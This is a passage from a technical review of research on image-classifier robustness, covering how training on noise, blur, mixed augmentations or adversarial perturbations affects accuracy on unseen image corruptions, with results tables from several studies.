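*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that training on distortions has narrow benefits. The researchers trained a separate ResNet-50 network for each type of distortion, starting from random weights rather than fine-tuning existing models. Each network sorted pictures into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair. The researchers also tested people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second before choosing a class.

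The specialised networks beat people by a large margin on the distortions they were trained on. In Dodge and Karam's earlier paper, *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), people still did better than networks fine-tuned on blur or noise. The two experiments used different classes and test conditions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. But training from scratch may well have helped the specialised networks, since Zhou and colleagues found on small images that it beats fine-tuning when the distortion is strong.

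Networks trained on a single distortion did badly on new kinds of noise. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black and others white. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance (6.25%) on the other. Networks trained without noise also scored close to chance on both, so training on the wrong noise neither helped nor hurt here. On other distortions, single-distortion training led to slight gains in a few cases and losses in others.

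Each of these specialists trained on only one kind of distortion, which may have made them narrower than networks fine-tuned on a mix of half clean and half distorted images. Narrow training is less likely to explain the results of another experiment, in which Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on every distortion except one. The first network's training left out uniform noise, and the second's left out salt-and-pepper noise. Each network learned its eight training conditions well but scored only 11–14% on the missing noise, even though it had trained on the other kind. A specialist in the missing noise scored above 70%.

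Networks trained on uniform noise paired with one other distortion did better than the single-distortion networks, including on a few distortions they had not been trained on. However, they had trained for 200 epochs instead of 100, and a network trained on uniform noise alone also improved with the longer schedule. Much of the apparent benefit of the second distortion may therefore come from longer training.

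### A vision transformer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) repeated the noise-and-blur experiment on ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer. Despite the title, they used distorted images rather than adversarial ones. They fine-tuned six copies of the model on 10,000 ImageNet pictures each, three with different strengths of Gaussian blur and three with different strengths of Gaussian noise.

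Accuracy on blurred images rose from 64.9% to 72.5% after tuning on the weakest blur, and to 75.3% after tuning on the strongest (level 4). Accuracy on noisy images followed the same pattern after tuning on noise. Tuning on either distortion led to little or no change in accuracy on the other, and accuracy on clean images didn't change much.

The stable accuracy on clean images is surprising, because Gao and colleagues don't mention including any in their fine-tuning sets, and VGG16's accuracy on clean images collapsed without them. The amount of training may explain the difference. The transformer was trained on at most 100,000 examples (ten passes through 10,000 images), while VGG16 was trained on more than three million.

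The test set had only 1,000 images, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of nearly three points. The ten-point gain on blur is far too large to be chance, but the test could easily miss a change of a point or two on clean or noisy images. Because the study covers only noise and blur, it can't show whether tuning on one type of blur helps with another.

### From one blur to another

Vasiljevic and colleagues found that much of the benefit of fine-tuning on one type of blur carries over to others. Besides defocus, they used camera shake, which smears the image along an irregular path, and motion blur, which smears it along a straight line. The table shows top-5 accuracies, and all the fine-tuned networks in it were also trained on sharp images.

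| VGG16 tuned on | Defocus, radius 4 | Defocus, radius 8 | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no blur (original) | 81.48% | 60.97% | 69.02% | 83.32% |
| defocus, radius 4 | 89.84% | 66.90% | 73.18% | 81.09% |
| defocus, radius 8 | 85.39% | 87.88% | 79.60% | 80.62% |
| defocus, four radii | 89.44% | 87.01% | 80.78% | 80.66% |
| camera shake | 87.79% | 82.36% | 88.84% | 88.52% |

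Tuning on camera shake raised accuracy under the strongest defocus blur by 21 points, about four fifths of the gain from tuning on that blur directly. It helped with motion blur too. Tuning on defocus helped with camera shake but lowered accuracy under motion blur by two or three points. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest this is because defocus removes fine detail in every direction, while motion blur removes it in only one. The camera-shake network had also trained on 10,000 different smears, a much more varied set than the discs used for defocus.

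### What changes inside a tuned network

Several experiments indicate that the early layers matter most. Zhou and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, tuning the first three layers worked about as well as tuning the whole network. The mixture of experts also supports this, since its experts could share their later layers without performing worse but needed their own early layers.

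Vasiljevic and colleagues studied VGG16's responses instead of its weights, recording which internal units were active at each stage for a sharp picture and its blurred copy. After fine-tuning, the two activation patterns still differed in the early layers but became similar in the last ones. This is compatible with the early layers needing to adapt, because changing their weights can alter what reaches the later layers. However, the published comparison shows only one picture.

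Tuning may work largely by changing how much the network relies on features it already has. In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) froze almost all of a ResNet-18 and tuned only the numbers that its normalisation layers use to rescale and shift each internal signal. This made the network considerably more robust to the corruptions it was tuned on. They conclude that networks trained on ordinary images already contain features that survive corruption but give them little weight. Dodge and Karam found a possible sign of the same process. They searched for pictures that would activate particular units in their tuned networks and found none for some units, which suggests that tuning had switched those units off.

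Gao and colleagues examined their transformer in three ways. They first used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final classifier to the signals at each intermediate layer, to see which class ranked highest there. On corrupted images, the correct class ranked first at an earlier layer in the tuned copies than in the original. The effect was larger for blur than for noise.

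They then measured how widely the model spreads its attention, meaning how much each patch of the image draws on the others. Tuning on blur changed this spread, but they interpret the change inconsistently. They describe the original model's attention to blurred images as more concentrated, yet conclude that tuning helps the model focus on specific patches.

For the third test, Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal signals as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the features of each clean image with those of its blurred copy at a layer near the end of the transformer. The two were about as similar in the original model as in the model tuned on the strongest blur. They take this as evidence that tuning did not fundamentally change the model's representations, which would fit Mummadi and colleagues'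 account. The test supports only the narrower conclusion that tuning did not bring blurred and clean images closer together at that layer, since the features could have changed for both kinds of image without changing their similarity.

### Repairing part of a network

If distortion harms some parts of a network more than others, correcting only those parts may be enough. *DeepCorrect* (Borkar and Karam, 2017) tested this on convolutional networks, which detect patterns such as edges by sliding small filters across the image. To find the most vulnerable filters, Borkar and Karam ran the network on distorted images, replaced one filter's output at a time with its output for the clean version, and measured how much accuracy recovered. They then attached small trainable blocks to the most vulnerable half to three quarters of the filters in selected layers, and left the original weights unchanged.

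| Network and distortion | Original | Fine-tuned | DeepCorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, blur | 23.05% | 45.96% | 50.71% |
| AlexNet, noise | 23.75% | 48.94% | 50.92% |
| ResNet-18, blur | 38.41% | 56.17% | 58.08% |
| ResNet-18, noise | 32.55% | 59.70% | 60.58% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produces most of the improvement, and the repair adds another one to five points. On AlexNet, the repair trained 2.8 million weights instead of 61 million. The larger network alone doesn't explain the gain, because blocks attached to the least vulnerable filters helped less. The full version needs about three times as much computation per image as the original AlexNet, but a compressed version needs hardly any more than the original and loses less than a point.

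Another option is to clean up the image before classifying it. Borkar and Karam put a standard noise-removal program in front of the original AlexNet and reached 50.32% on noisy images, slightly better than fine-tuning. But the program needs the strength of the noise as an input, and a comparable program for blur left accuracy below that of the original network. Vasiljevic and colleagues had more success when they gave a deblurring program the exact blur. The original VGG16 scored 87.00% on the deblurred images, almost the same as the 87.15% a fine-tuned network scored on the blurred ones, but deblurring took about four minutes per image.

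### Side effects across fifteen corruptions

In *AR2*, Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) use another repair method to make the broadest measurement of how tuning on one corruption affects others. The method relies on class activation maps, which show the parts of a picture that count towards a given class. It trains the network to produce the same map for a corrupted image as the original network produces for the clean version, and alternates this with ordinary fine-tuning on clean and corrupted images. The researchers repaired a separate copy of the network for each of the 15 benchmark corruptions and tested every copy on all 15, giving 210 combinations in which the training and test corruptions differ.

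On CIFAR-10-C, only seven of the 210 combinations got worse, and many improved substantially. However, the original network was probably undertrained, since the repairs lowered its error rate on clean images from 8.6% to between 6.1% and 7.5%. Some of the improvement on other corruptions may therefore come from extra training in general, which weakens the evidence against narrowness. ImageNet-C gives a fairer test because error on clean images barely changed, from 23.9% to between 23.8% and 24.5%. On that benchmark, 138 of the 210 combinations stayed the same or improved, and the other 72 got worse by an average of 0.84 points of corruption error. Repairing one corruption therefore rarely does serious harm to performance on the others. These counts are less clear about how much it helps, because they group unchanged results with improved ones.

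The method's headline scores need more caution. The method cut the mean corruption error on CIFAR-10-C from 94.2 to 30.4, while fine-tuning alone cut it to 82.0. But each of the 15 results behind these averages comes from a network trained on the corruption used in the test, so the averages can't be compared with the score of one network that must handle all 15. The fine-tuning baseline is also suspiciously weak. It lowered the corruption error for Gaussian noise only from 186.0 to 166.0, while the same basic approach roughly doubled AlexNet's accuracy on noise in Borkar and Karam's tests. Zhang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning alone raised the error rate on clean CIFAR-100 images from 27.4% to 31.7%, an unusually large increase.

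Researchers often test models on the same corruptions they used in training. Drenkow and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and found 18 that included corruptions in training, and in ten of those the test corruptions appeared to match. They conclude that training on a narrow set of corruptions gives robustness only to similar conditions, and that real-world conditions are too varied to cover this way. They rely most heavily on Geirhos and colleagues and cite five other studies with consistent findings.

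Most of the evidence on noise and blur fits the conclusion that fine-tuning on one distortion helps only with similar ones, but it is hard to tell in advance which distortions count as similar. Training on camera shake helps with defocus, while training on salt-and-pepper noise does not help with uniform noise, which looks almost the same to a person. Training on Gaussian noise of a carefully chosen strength can help even with corruptions that look nothing like it.

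## When does training on one kind of noise help with other corruptions?

Training on Gaussian noise can also make a network better at recognising blurred, pixelated and compressed pictures. This is the main counterexample to the view that training on distorted images doesn't help with unseen corruptions. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) still cites Geirhos and colleagues for that view.

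### Gaussian noise of a tuned strength

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. They added Gaussian noise to half of the images in every batch and left the rest clean. They tuned the standard deviation of the noise and found that about 0.5 worked best, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. The most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is weaker, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

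| Training | Clean accuracy | All 15 corruptions | The 12 without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, five strengths from 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| adversarial noise, pixels independent | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| adversarial noise, neighbouring pixels related | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |

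The ten-point gain over all 15 corruptions overstates the transfer, because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 and two others are similar to it. The last column is a fairer test, and there training with noise of strength 0.5 adds 4.8 points while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. Rusak and colleagues chose the strength by its score on ImageNet-C itself, so some of the gain may be specific to that benchmark.

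They also trained a network on speckle noise, which is within the benchmark's rules because Hendrycks and Dietterich had set it aside for tuning. This raised accuracy over all 15 corruptions to 46.4%. On the 12 corruptions that aren't noise, accuracy rose by about two points, judging from the published results for each corruption.

### Learned adversarial noise

Rusak and colleagues next looked for the most harmful noise they could train on. In their method, adversarial noise training (ANT), the attacker picks one noise distribution for all the images instead of a separate change for each. A tiny network with about a thousand weights, the generator, produces the noise. Training works as follows:

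1. Feed random numbers from a bell curve into the generator, which reshapes them one pixel at a time. Scale the resulting noise to a fixed l2 size of 135, about the size of Gaussian noise of strength 0.5 once colour values stay within their valid range.
2. Add this noise to training images and adjust the generator's weights to raise the classifier's loss.
3. Update the classifier on a batch that is 50% clean images, 30% images with noise from the current generator, and 20% images with noise from saved earlier generators.
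4. Alternate between generator and classifier updates. Every third of an epoch, replace the generator with a new one trained from scratch against the current classifier.

The learned noise is much more harmful than Gaussian noise. For the median test image, Gaussian noise had to reach an l2 size of 39 before the standard network got the answer wrong, while learned noise had to reach only 16. Training on Gaussian noise raised these thresholds to 75 and 32, and ANT raised them to 137 and 95.

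This large gain in noise resistance barely carried over to other kinds of corruption. On the 12 corruptions without noise, ANT beat plain Gaussian training by only 0.6 points, and without the saved generators it did slightly worse than Gaussian training. A second version of ANT lets the generator relate neighbouring pixels, which produces small clumps of noise that look rather like snowflakes. It scored 39% on snow, against 35% for Gaussian training, but no better on average. Most of the transfer to other corruptions therefore comes from plain Gaussian noise.

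### Why earlier experiments found so little transfer

Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on uniform noise failed on salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa. Rusak and colleagues attributed the difference between that result and their own to noise strength, since the earlier experiments used far heavier noise. They did not test this explanation by retraining their network at those strengths. The experiments also differed in other ways; for example, Geirhos and colleagues started from random weights.

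Some other results support the explanation. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, from 24% to 57%. Transfer also occurs when training starts from random weights. Ford and colleagues (2019) trained an Inception v3 network this way on noise of random strength, from zero to 0.4. The results that Rusak and colleagues reprint imply a gain of 4.0 points on the 12 non-noise corruptions. Fine-tuning the same type of network with noise of strength 0.5 gained 5.4 points.

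The strongest evidence comes from Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Like Geirhos and colleagues, they trained networks on every corruption except one and tested them on the one left out, but they used CIFAR-10-C at its ordinary severities. Accuracy on the left-out corruption improved in 12 of the 13 cases they could test. On impulse noise it rose from 54% to 90%, whereas comparable networks in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment scored 11–14% on the left-out noise. Very heavy noise may also hide a partial benefit, because a network can improve somewhat and still score close to chance.

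Rusak and colleagues also list Dodge and Karam's experiment as a negative result, but it conflicts with their own results less than it seems. The experiment used half clean batches and noise of up to about 0.39 on the same scale. On Caltech101, noise tuning raised the blur score by about five points, within the four-to-eleven-point range that Rusak and colleagues measured on different blurs.

### Overfitting to the strength of the noise

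The clean half of each batch turns out to matter a great deal, for a geometric reason. A noise pattern for a CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 random numbers. With so many numbers, large and small values balance out, so the l2 size hardly varies from one pattern to the next. For noise of strength σ it is close to

σ × √3,072

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 on a 32×32 colour image has a typical L2 length of 2.77, and nearly every noise pattern is within 4% of that length. The noisy copies of an image therefore lie on a thin shell around the clean one. Training on them lowers the average loss on the shell, but the training loss does not constrain how the model behaves inside it.

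Kireev and colleagues trained a network with noise of strength 0.05 on every image, then measured its loss on 1,000 test images at noise strengths from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose on both cleaner and noisier images, a result they call σ-overfitting.

Leaving half of the training images clean gives the network examples at the centre of the shell. On CIFAR-10-C, with each method at its best noise strength, adding noise to every image raised accuracy from 74.6% to 80.5%, and adding it to half raised accuracy to 85.0%. Without the three noise corruptions, average accuracy was about 80.1% for standard training, 79.4% for noise on every image and 83.9% for noise on half. The average gain from adding noise to every image therefore came entirely from the noise corruptions, and average accuracy on the other corruptions improved only when half of the images were clean.

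The gap was larger on ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth ImageNet class. Noise on every image lowered corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 46.7%, even at the weakest strength tried. Noise on half of the images raised it to 55.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 83.8%, a much larger loss than in Rusak and colleagues' fine-tuning. Leaving half of the images clean is only a partial fix, because the loss still had a hump at intermediate noise strengths.

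Rusak and colleagues' network trained on five noise strengths did worse on corruptions other than noise than the one trained on a single strength, even though drawing the strength at random should also fill in the shell. All five strengths were below 0.5, so the comparison doesn't show whether the mixing or the weaker noise was responsible.

Even with clean images in the batch, noise training harms some corruptions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with standard training:

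| Corruption | Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet-C, noise on half | Kireev and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C, noise on half | Kireev and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C, noise on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | +29 | +43.7 | +40.7 |
| glass blur | +11 | +22.7 | +19.4 |
| pixelation | +10 | +11.0 | +10.7 |
| JPEG compression | +9 | +10.5 | +9.3 |
| frost | +6 | +6.6 | +6.6 |
| defocus blur | +8 | +2.7 | −5.0 |
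| motion blur | +4 | +3.1 | −7.1 |
| brightness | 0 | −2.1 | −2.3 |
| contrast | 0 | −10.1 | −18.0 |
| fog | −2 | −9.8 | −17.0 |

### Fine detail and broad structure

Yin and colleagues explain these results in terms of spatial frequency. Any image can be described as a sum of waves, with broad areas of light and dark at low frequencies and fine detail at high frequencies. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies. Noise therefore obscures fine detail first, and a network trained on it learns to rely on broad structure. Relying on broad structure should help with corruptions that mainly spoil fine detail, but hurt with fog and contrast changes, which alter the broad areas of light and dark.

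To place each corruption on this scale, they measured the share of its energy that lies in high frequencies:

share = ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² ÷ ‖C(x) − x‖²

Here x is the clean picture, C(x) the corrupted one, and H a filter that keeps only the finest detail. Noise training generally helped more with corruptions that had a higher share.

They also tested the mechanism directly, first by adding random noise of a fixed size, restricted to the lowest frequencies, to CIFAR-10 test images. The standard network made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained one, but the noise-trained network did far better on high-frequency noise. In a second experiment, they trained a network without added noise on images filtered to remove fine detail. This reproduced the main gains and losses of noise training. Accuracy rose from 57% to 88% on glass blur, but fell from 90% to 82% on fog and from 82% to 69%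 on contrast.

The account fits the top and bottom of the table well but not the middle. Training with noise on half of the images helped with motion blur, while training with noise on all of them hurt, even though motion blur affects the same frequencies in both cases. Kireev and colleagues attribute the improvement on blur to the clean images, which reduce σ-overfitting. A network trained only on noisy images may do badly on blurred ones because they are too smooth.

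Yin and colleagues found a clearer failure when they trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average energy at each frequency as the fog corruption. Accuracy on the mildest fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9%, and on the most severe from 74.3% to 46.3%, so matching the corruption's frequencies was not enough to make the training help. The researchers suggest that a network can safely ignore fine detail but not the low frequencies, which contain most of the picture. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) similarly argues that perturbing the low frequencies destroys the normal statistics of a photograph.

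### Similarity between training and test distortions

Another explanation is that training helps when some of the training images resemble the corrupted test images, even if a different operation produced them. For example, an overlay of several shifted copies of a picture looks much like motion blur. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that training on such overlays improved accuracy on motion blur, while training on overlays of colour changes did not.

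To measure similarity, they ran clean and altered pictures through an ordinary trained network and compared the signals in its last hidden layer. For an alteration t,

f(t) = average over pictures x of [g(t(x)) − g(x)]

where g(x) is the list of signals for picture x. The distance from a training scheme to a corruption is then the distance between the corruption's average f and the f of the closest alteration in a large sample from the scheme. They used the closest alteration instead of the average one because a network needs very few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero.

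Mintun and colleagues compared 512 training schemes, one for every combination of nine simple operations such as rotation and shifting. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a smaller distance between the augmented and corrupted images went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Brightness was an exception. The correlations don't prove that similarity causes the improvement, but they led to a testable prediction: methods that do well on ImageNet-C should do less well on corruptions unlike those in it.

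ImageNet-C̄ contains ten corruptions, chosen from 30 new ones because they were the furthest from those in ImageNet-C and adjusted to be about equally hard for a standard network. The selection was made before any robust method's results were examined. The ANT network trained on noise with related neighbouring pixels cut the error by 9.3 points on ImageNet-C but by only 3.8 on ImageNet-C̄. For Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a random square of each image, the gain fell from 8.8 points to 1.1. Five other robust networks that don't depend mainly on altered training images showed no consistent drop in their gains, so the new set isn't harder in general.

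Almost all of ANT's remaining gain came from three of the ten corruptions, a type of pixel noise and two wave patterns. On the other seven, which include sparkles and a checkerboard, its error averaged 2.6 points higher than the standard network's. The comparison is not exact, because Mintun and colleagues used ANT's published weights, which came from a different training set-up. It still suggests that the transfer Rusak and colleagues found on ImageNet-C doesn't extend to every kind of corruption.

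Neither explanation covers all the results. Similarity explains why training on fog noise doesn't help with fog, since the two look different despite their matching frequencies, but it doesn't explain why the loss is so large. The frequency account gives a reason for Gaussian noise to help with defocus blur, but similarity gives no obvious one, since blur removes detail instead of adding it. Both explanations predict at least some transfer between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise, which are alike in frequency and appearance, so heavy noise or overfitting still seems to be part of the reason transfer failed in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments.

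### Mixed augmentation

If similarity matters and a few relevant examples are enough, a sensible response to unknown corruptions is to train on many different alterations. The best-known method of this kind comes from Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*. It puts each picture through three random chains of one to three operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colour levels, and blends the results with random weights. It then blends this mixture with the original:

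x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + w₃·x₃)

Here x₁ to x₃ are the outputs of the three chains, the weights w add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. Blending keeps the picture recognisable, while a single long chain can ruin it. The method makes two such versions of each picture and adds a penalty to the loss when the network's probabilities for the original and the two versions differ.

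Hendrycks and colleagues left noise, blur, contrast, brightness and other operations that overlap with the benchmark out of AugMix. It still cut the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5% across four types of network. In Rusak and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet-C, AugMix reached 50.4% accuracy on the 12 non-noise corruptions, against 47.1% for training on Gaussian noise. It was also more accurate on clean images, at 77.5%. Training on Gaussian noise remained far better on the noise corruptions.

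Leaving the test's exact operations out of training doesn't remove all overlap with the test. Rusak and colleagues point out that reducing the number of colour levels looks much like JPEG compression. AugMix's gain shrank from 8.9 points to 5.3 on Mintun and colleagues' dissimilar corruptions, but it kept a far larger share of its gain than Patch Gaussian did.

AugMix is now more often a baseline or a part of other methods than the leading method. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) report in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* that NoisyMix is the top method for CIFAR corruptions on RobustBench. NoisyMix combines AugMix with noise and blends of different training images, and applies the noise and blending to the network's internal signals as well as its inputs. Their own method trains on real and computer-generated pictures, some repainted in the style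 of random artworks, and reaches 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

On ImageNet, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, compared several ways of training a ResNet-50 by mean corruption error, where lower is better:

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| TrivialAugment (simpler random alterations) | 70.3 | 75.5 |
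| Mixup (blends of two training images) | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| modern recipe (stronger alterations and better optimisation) | 66.5 | 66.1 |

AugMix comes last among the improved methods on ImageNet-C, but this version seems weak. Rusak and colleagues measured an error of 65 for the network that AugMix's developers released, slightly better than the modern recipe's 66.5. The modern recipe is clearly more accurate on clean images, at 80.7% against 77.5% for the released AugMix network.

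## Does adversarial training protect against ordinary image corruptions?

Adversarial training doesn't use images corrupted by fog, blur or compression, so any protection against them is a side effect. Researchers have measured effects ranging from a gain of about eight percentage points to a loss of about ten. Most of this variation comes from the training budget, the dataset and the mix of corruptions in the test.

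### How far corruptions lie outside the budget

An attacker who uses the full 8/255 budget on every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image moves it an l2 distance of

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74

and no permitted change is larger. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the image about √3,072 × 0.1, or 5.5. It also changes about three quarters of the values by more than 8/255.

Kireev and colleagues measured how far each corruption in CIFAR-10-C moves an image on average at each severity. In 69 of the 75 cases, the average distance is more than 1.74, the farthest that adversarial training at 8/255 can move an image. The most severe fog moves an image 10.2 on average, and the most severe brightness change moves it 13.0.

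How far a corruption moves an image is a poor predictor of how much it lowers accuracy, though. Gaussian noise moves images less on average than fog or brightness changes do, but a standard network's accuracy is 47.1% on noisy images, compared with 88.5% on fog and 93.3% on changed brightness. Elastic distortion even moves images less as its severity increases. The large distances therefore make it surprising, but not impossible, that adversarial training would protect against corruptions.

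### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give a reason to expect some transfer. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose correct and incorrect answers lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Gaussian noise moves an image in thousands of directions at once, but only the movement straight towards the boundary can change the answer. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If a share μ of the noisy copies crosses the boundary, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

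d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve below it. For an error rate of 1%, it is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is then only 0.23 away, although a typical noisy copy is 5.5 away. Nearly all of the noise moves the image parallel to the boundary, while an attacker moves it straight across.

The same formula shows how training on tiny changes could help with large random ones. If training doubled the distance to the boundary from 0.23 to 0.46, the error rate under the same noise would fall from 1% to about two in a million.

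Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise strength that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network differed most from the prediction, and its errors were further away than its performance in noise would suggest.

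They also apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. If a model's error rate in noise of strength σ is μ, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For example, for most images with noise of strength 0.1 to be more than 0.5 away from any error, the error rate in that noise must be below about three in ten million.

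The theorem concerns attacks on images that are already noisy. It doesn't prove that a network which resists attacks on clean images will do well in noise. That inference depends on real networks behaving roughly like linear ones, and Ford and colleagues found an exception in Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit network, which resisted small attacks better than a standard network but did no better in noise. The argument also covers only Gaussian noise, so it gives no reason to expect protection against fog or blur.

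Conversely, training on noisy images protects slightly against adversarial attacks. Rusak and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks with a tiny l-infinity budget of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255. A standard ResNet-50 kept 18.1% accuracy, one fine-tuned on Gaussian noise kept 28.1%, and an adversarially trained one kept 58.5%.

Ford and colleagues suggest using noise as a quick check on new defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the input, that other researchers had already shown to rely on gradient masking. None improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. The check takes little compute and doesn't depend on gradients, but the digit network shows that it could also reject a defence that does resist small attacks.

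### Conflicting results

Hendrycks and Dietterich reported an early gain from adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's logits for a clean image and for its attacked version. They tested it on a Tiny ImageNet version of ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C made of short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. The network's prediction changed between frames 41% less often than a standard network's.

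This result is weaker evidence than later citations suggest. Rusak and colleagues cite it as a gain on corrupted images, but the test measured how stable the network's answers were when images changed slightly, and a network can score well on that while giving wrong answers. Other researchers had also shown that attacks could defeat the method, so the network became more stable without gaining much adversarial robustness.

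Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training helped with some of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and hurt with others. They tested Mądry and colleagues' network, which was adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 8/255, and a network trained on Gaussian noise. Both beat a standard network on average, even when Gaussian noise was excluded. Adversarial training did better than noise training on every type of blur but worse on noise. Both did much worse than standard training on fog and contrast. On the most severe contrast change, the adversarially trained network classified 55.3% of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the standard one.

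Rusak and colleagues found large losses on ImageNet-C. They tested two adversarially trained networks that other teams had produced, including a ResNet-50 from the "free" training method:

| Corruption | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fog | 45.8% | 5.8% | 49.1% | 4.6% |
| contrast | 39.1% | 7.8% | 42.8% | 9.3% |
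| defocus blur | 38.7% | 21.4% | 45.1% | 22.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| glass blur | 26.8% | 30.8% | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| JPEG compression | 53.4% | 56.3% | 60.5% | 58.0% |
| pixelation | 44.8% | 53.4% | 50.5% | 54.1% |
| all 15 | 39.2% | 29.1% | 45.0% | 35.0% |

Fog and contrast account for about half of the average loss in both networks. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 also lost about 15 points on clean images, more than the 10 it lost on corrupted ones, so part of its loss on corrupted images has little to do with the corruption.

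On MNIST-C, a set of altered handwritten digits, all three adversarially robust networks that Rusak and colleagues tested did worse than standard networks of the same design. The one from Mądry and colleagues scored 75.6% overall, compared with 86.9% for its standard counterpart. It scored 27% rather than 88% on changed brightness and 55% rather than 96% on impulse noise, but did better on fog, with 63% rather than 50%. Tramèr and Boneh found that a digit network can resist small attacks by ignoring pixel values below a threshold. This may explain the two large losses, since both corruptions can push black background pixels past such a threshold.

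### Smaller training budgets

The networks in these tests were trained with perturbation budgets chosen for resisting attacks. Kireev and colleagues instead tuned the budget for corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, their standard ResNet-18 scored 74.6%. Adversarial training at the usual budget of 8/255 gave 73.8%, but training at 1/255 gave 82.7%. Training on l2 attacks reached 83.4% with a budget of 0.1, a fifth of the usual l2 budget.

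Choosing the perturbation budgets on the test corruptions could have inflated these results. Kireev and colleagues repeated the choice using only the four corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had set aside for tuning, and got the same budgets on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with l2 attacks gave a similar gain on a larger network, raising accuracy from 75.6% to 85.5%.

The best budget varies a great deal from one corruption to another. This table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C after training with different l2 budgets:

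| Corruption | No attack | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| motion blur | 79.1% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 80.0% | 75.3% |
| brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
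| contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| all 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

A smaller perturbation budget reduces the loss of accuracy on fog and contrast, but even the smallest budget causes some loss. Training on Gaussian noise also lowers accuracy on these two corruptions, and Yin and colleagues' frequency explanation would fit that result too.

Noise accounts for about two thirds of the overall gain. At a budget of 0.1, average accuracy rises from 52.9% to 81.6% on the three noise corruptions and from 80.1% to 83.8% on the other 12. This fits Ford and colleagues' argument, which predicts a benefit for noise and doesn't cover other corruptions.

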